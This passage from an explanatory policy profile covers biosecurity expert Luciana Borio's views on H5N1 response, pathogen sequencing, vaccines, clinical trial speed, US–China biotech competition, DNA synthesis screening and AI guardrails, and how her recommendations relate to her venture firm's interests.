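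Borio's remark about speed bumps doesn't fit this group very well. A trained biologist could get past some safeguards that would stop an amateur, but would still have colleagues, an employer and suppliers who might notice something odd. Her call for a culture of responsibility among biologists is more relevant than her doubts about guardrails. The anthrax letters of 2001, which led to her first notable paper, are the obvious precedent, because the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory.

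## What policies does she support for AI-enabled biology and biodefense?

Two conversations are the best guide to the policies Borio has supported since 2023. In mid-2024 she discussed bird flu with Jaime Yassif, NTI's vice president for biological policy, and NTI's *The World is Watching* reports her recommendations, partly in paraphrase. In the other, the March 2025 podcast, she warned against overregulation of biotechnology as a whole, which is the closest she came in either conversation to a policy on AI-enabled biology. She was more specific about biodefense, where she wants governments to find outbreaks earlier and to test and deliver vaccines and drugs faster.

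### Finding and containing outbreaks

When Borio spoke to Yassif, H5N1 bird flu had recently appeared in US dairy cattle for the first time and had infected herds in 13 states. A few people had caught it from animals. It was not spreading from person to person, but every infected herd gave it more chances to adapt to humans.

Borio wanted the federal government to lead the response and give local governments the resources to carry it out. She thought officials undervalued distribution, because stockpiling vaccines doesn't guarantee that people get them quickly. Officials also needed the cooperation of farmers and farmworkers, and "you cannot just stockpile trust." Farm owners have little reason to report sick cows if the report identifies the farm. Borio acknowledged that their privacy could conflict with disease control and wanted a compromise, though NTI's summary doesn't include a specific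 one. In December 2024 the Department of Agriculture ordered national testing of raw milk, which can reveal infected herds that nobody has reported.

She also said that governments must act early to stop exponential spread, even if the response seems heavy-handed at first. Yet she wanted the government to test burdensome measures, such as protective equipment for farmworkers, before calling for them. Doing both is hard once a virus is spreading among people. If cases double every week, weekly cases grow sixteenfold during a four-week study. It is easier if the studies are done before the virus spreads that way, and in mid-2024 there was still time for them.

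In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Borio described England as a model for surveillance. She praised the National Health Service for working with Oxford Nanopore Technologies, a British maker of gene sequencing machines, to detect pathogens "before they become a problem," and hoped more countries would do the same. An ordinary laboratory test looks for one virus or a short list of them. Sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen the doctor has not considered. The difficulty in her 2001 anthrax cases was that doctors had not considered anthrax.

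England's single public health service can adopt such a program nationally. The United States would have to persuade many separate hospitals and insurers, and someone would have to pay for sequencing even when the result doesn't change a patient's treatment. Borio didn't discuss the cost.

### Vaccines and drugs

Endy complained in the podcast that the United States funds biosecurity in bursts, rushing to respond to each disaster and then forgetting about it. Borio agreed. As an example, she cited officials who are calm about pandemic flu because scientists already know how to make flu vaccines. She said many people would still die if the vaccine required two doses and was 60% effective in healthy adults.

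Borio wanted new kinds of treatment, which she thought were "totally within reach." Suppose a flu would kill 1,000 people in a city without a vaccine. If everyone got both doses of a vaccine in time and it prevented 60% of the deaths, 400 would still die, and more would die if the virus arrived between the doses. The toll might be lower because vaccinated people may also infect fewer others, but a country with only such a vaccine would still need good drugs.

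In her conversation with Yassif, Borio asked the government to invest in vaccines made for the current outbreak and to compare the designs objectively. She warned against assuming that what worked for seasonal flu or COVID-19 would work for H5N1. Federal policy has since moved away from this advice. The Department of Health and Human Services canceled a contract with Moderna for an mRNA bird flu vaccine in May 2025, and that August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

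Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Borio sees more promise in mRNA, including for treating cancer. She wanted evidence for each design, so her standard wouldn't rule out Kennedy's objection to these vaccines, but it would be a reason to finish the studies that could settle the question.

She opposed forcing people to be vaccinated. She thought officials should explain the risks and benefits and respect the choice of someone who would rather risk the disease. She didn't address the usual objection that a person who refuses a vaccine may also infect others.

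Borio was more cautious than Endy about manufacturing. Endy imagined sending out DNA instructions so that people anywhere could grow their own medicines, tests and vaccines without a central factory. Borio liked the idea because access had been so unequal in past pandemics. But she said her years in government had taught her to look for bottlenecks, and she named needles and syringes, raw materials and skilled workers.

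Endy answered that colleagues at Stanford were engineering skin microbes that could immunize people through a cream. A cream would remove the need for needles but not for skilled workers. Neither of them discussed the security problem. Someone might use the same equipment to grow something harmful, and officials would find many small producers harder to supervise than a few factories.

### Clinical trials and competition with China

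Borio said she had long been skeptical of China's biotechnology industry because of its data, regulators and capital markets. But by 2025 she thought China was "clearly outpacing us," and she pointed to new companies built on Chinese intellectual property and to American firms' dependence on Chinese manufacturers. Both are good reasons to think the industry is strong, but neither shows that the data are reliable, which was one of her earlier concerns and matters because even a fast clinical trial is of little use without reliable results.

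She also complained that Americans are "so slow" at running clinical trials, while China is moving fast. The speed of trials matters for biodefense as well as for business. In 2024 she had said the federal government should build up the infrastructure for trials so that researchers could respond quickly to an outbreak. Hospitals might, for example, agree on contracts and a draft protocol in advance, leaving only the details of the new disease to fill in. The ZMapp trial shows the harm a late start can do. In the podcast she didn't blame the FDA for the delays or propose that it accept weaker evidence.

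She told the host, Martin Giles, that her top three priorities for the new administration and Congress were attention to biology, talent and funding. She said people around the Oval Office "get very anxious when you say the word biology" and run the other way. She also said this was no time to restrict the recruitment of talent or disrupt basic science, and that the country was undermining its own interests. She didn't say which actions she meant, but the administration was then canceling research grants.

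She also endorsed Endy's broad program of education, research, entrepreneurship and manufacturing. He then asked for a national laboratory for biological measurement, ten times as much National Science Foundation money for biology, and tax-free bonds to finance American factories. Borio didn't comment on these requests.

Borio wanted to respond to Chinese competition by strengthening American science and industry. In December 2025, Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. Borio saw dependence on Chinese manufacturers as a weakness, but she didn't say whether the government should limit their business. Such limits might encourage companies to build factories in the United States, but they could also raise costs and delay products while those factories are being built.

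She didn't discuss AI competition with China. CFR covered biotechnology again in July 2026 with Thomas Bollyky's *The Biotech Race*, but its page doesn't list Borio as a participant.

### Rules for research, DNA orders and AI models

In the podcast, Borio comes closest to proposing a policy on dual-use research when she calls for a culture of responsibility. This approach relies on scientists, and presumably their employers and journals, to turn down experiments whose risks outweigh their value. But scientists who propose a risky experiment usually believe it is worthwhile, as the researchers who altered H5N1 in 2011 did, though their critics disagreed. A shared sense of responsibility doesn't settle who should decide in such disputes. The White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026, more than a year after the podcast, so her podcast remarks don't show whether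 she supports it.

Neither the podcast nor NTI's summary includes a proposal from her on synthesis screening, or on testing AI models and limiting access to them.

Others, including NTI, have asked for more formal controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, called for stricter screening of DNA orders and for national and international guardrails on AI systems. The Trump administration generally wants fewer rules for AI, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that government experts evaluate advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological weapons.

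A condition on federal funding would not reach every buyer, because a start-up funded only by private investment could still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Neither the United States nor China yet has a mandatory national system for screening orders, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Borio's objection that guardrails are only speed bumps for malicious people applies to screening too, since an attacker might avoid the companies that screen. But ChinaTalk notes that the alternatives are still limited. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory can't simply print a pathogen, and cost and sequence length restrict other workarounds. Screening can therefore block one of the easiest routes, though not all of them.

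### Speed, safeguards and ARCH's interests

Borio agreed when Giles suggested that her answer about risk came down to "getting the balance right." She seems to see some conflict between speed and safeguards in regulating research, where she worries that "super safe systems" will hold back new medicines. In an outbreak, she treats speed as protection because a faster trial or an earlier diagnosis saves lives. On bird flu, she was willing for the government to intervene before the danger was certain.

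Synthesis screening may involve less conflict than her warning suggests. Most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers, and a legitimate customer would mainly lose time when a supplier questioned an order. An American requirement also would not necessarily help Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk reports that GenScript and a company in the BGI group, both large Chinese-linked suppliers, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening orders and customers. But this commitment is voluntary, and they could stop screening if it put them at a commercial disadvantage.

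Much of what Borio recommends would benefit her employer, ARCH Venture Partners. Faster trials, more money for science and light regulation would all help the young companies that ARCH finances. ARCH's *News* page reported in April 2026 that Paradigm Health, which ARCH backs, would provide the FDA with technology to monitor clinical trials in real time. This might help with the delays Borio complained about, but it also gives ARCH a financial interest in how the FDA oversees trials. The next month, the page reported that the drugmaker Lilly would buy a vaccine company for up to $1.55 billion. It is unclear whether Borio had any part in either deal.

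Her interest in ARCH's success doesn't make her arguments wrong, and it can't explain all of them. She was already asking for quick, reliable trials during the Ebola epidemic, seven years before she joined the firm. Her warning about overregulation deserves more scrutiny, because it closely matches ARCH's interests and she gave no example of a safeguard that had delayed a useful medicine.
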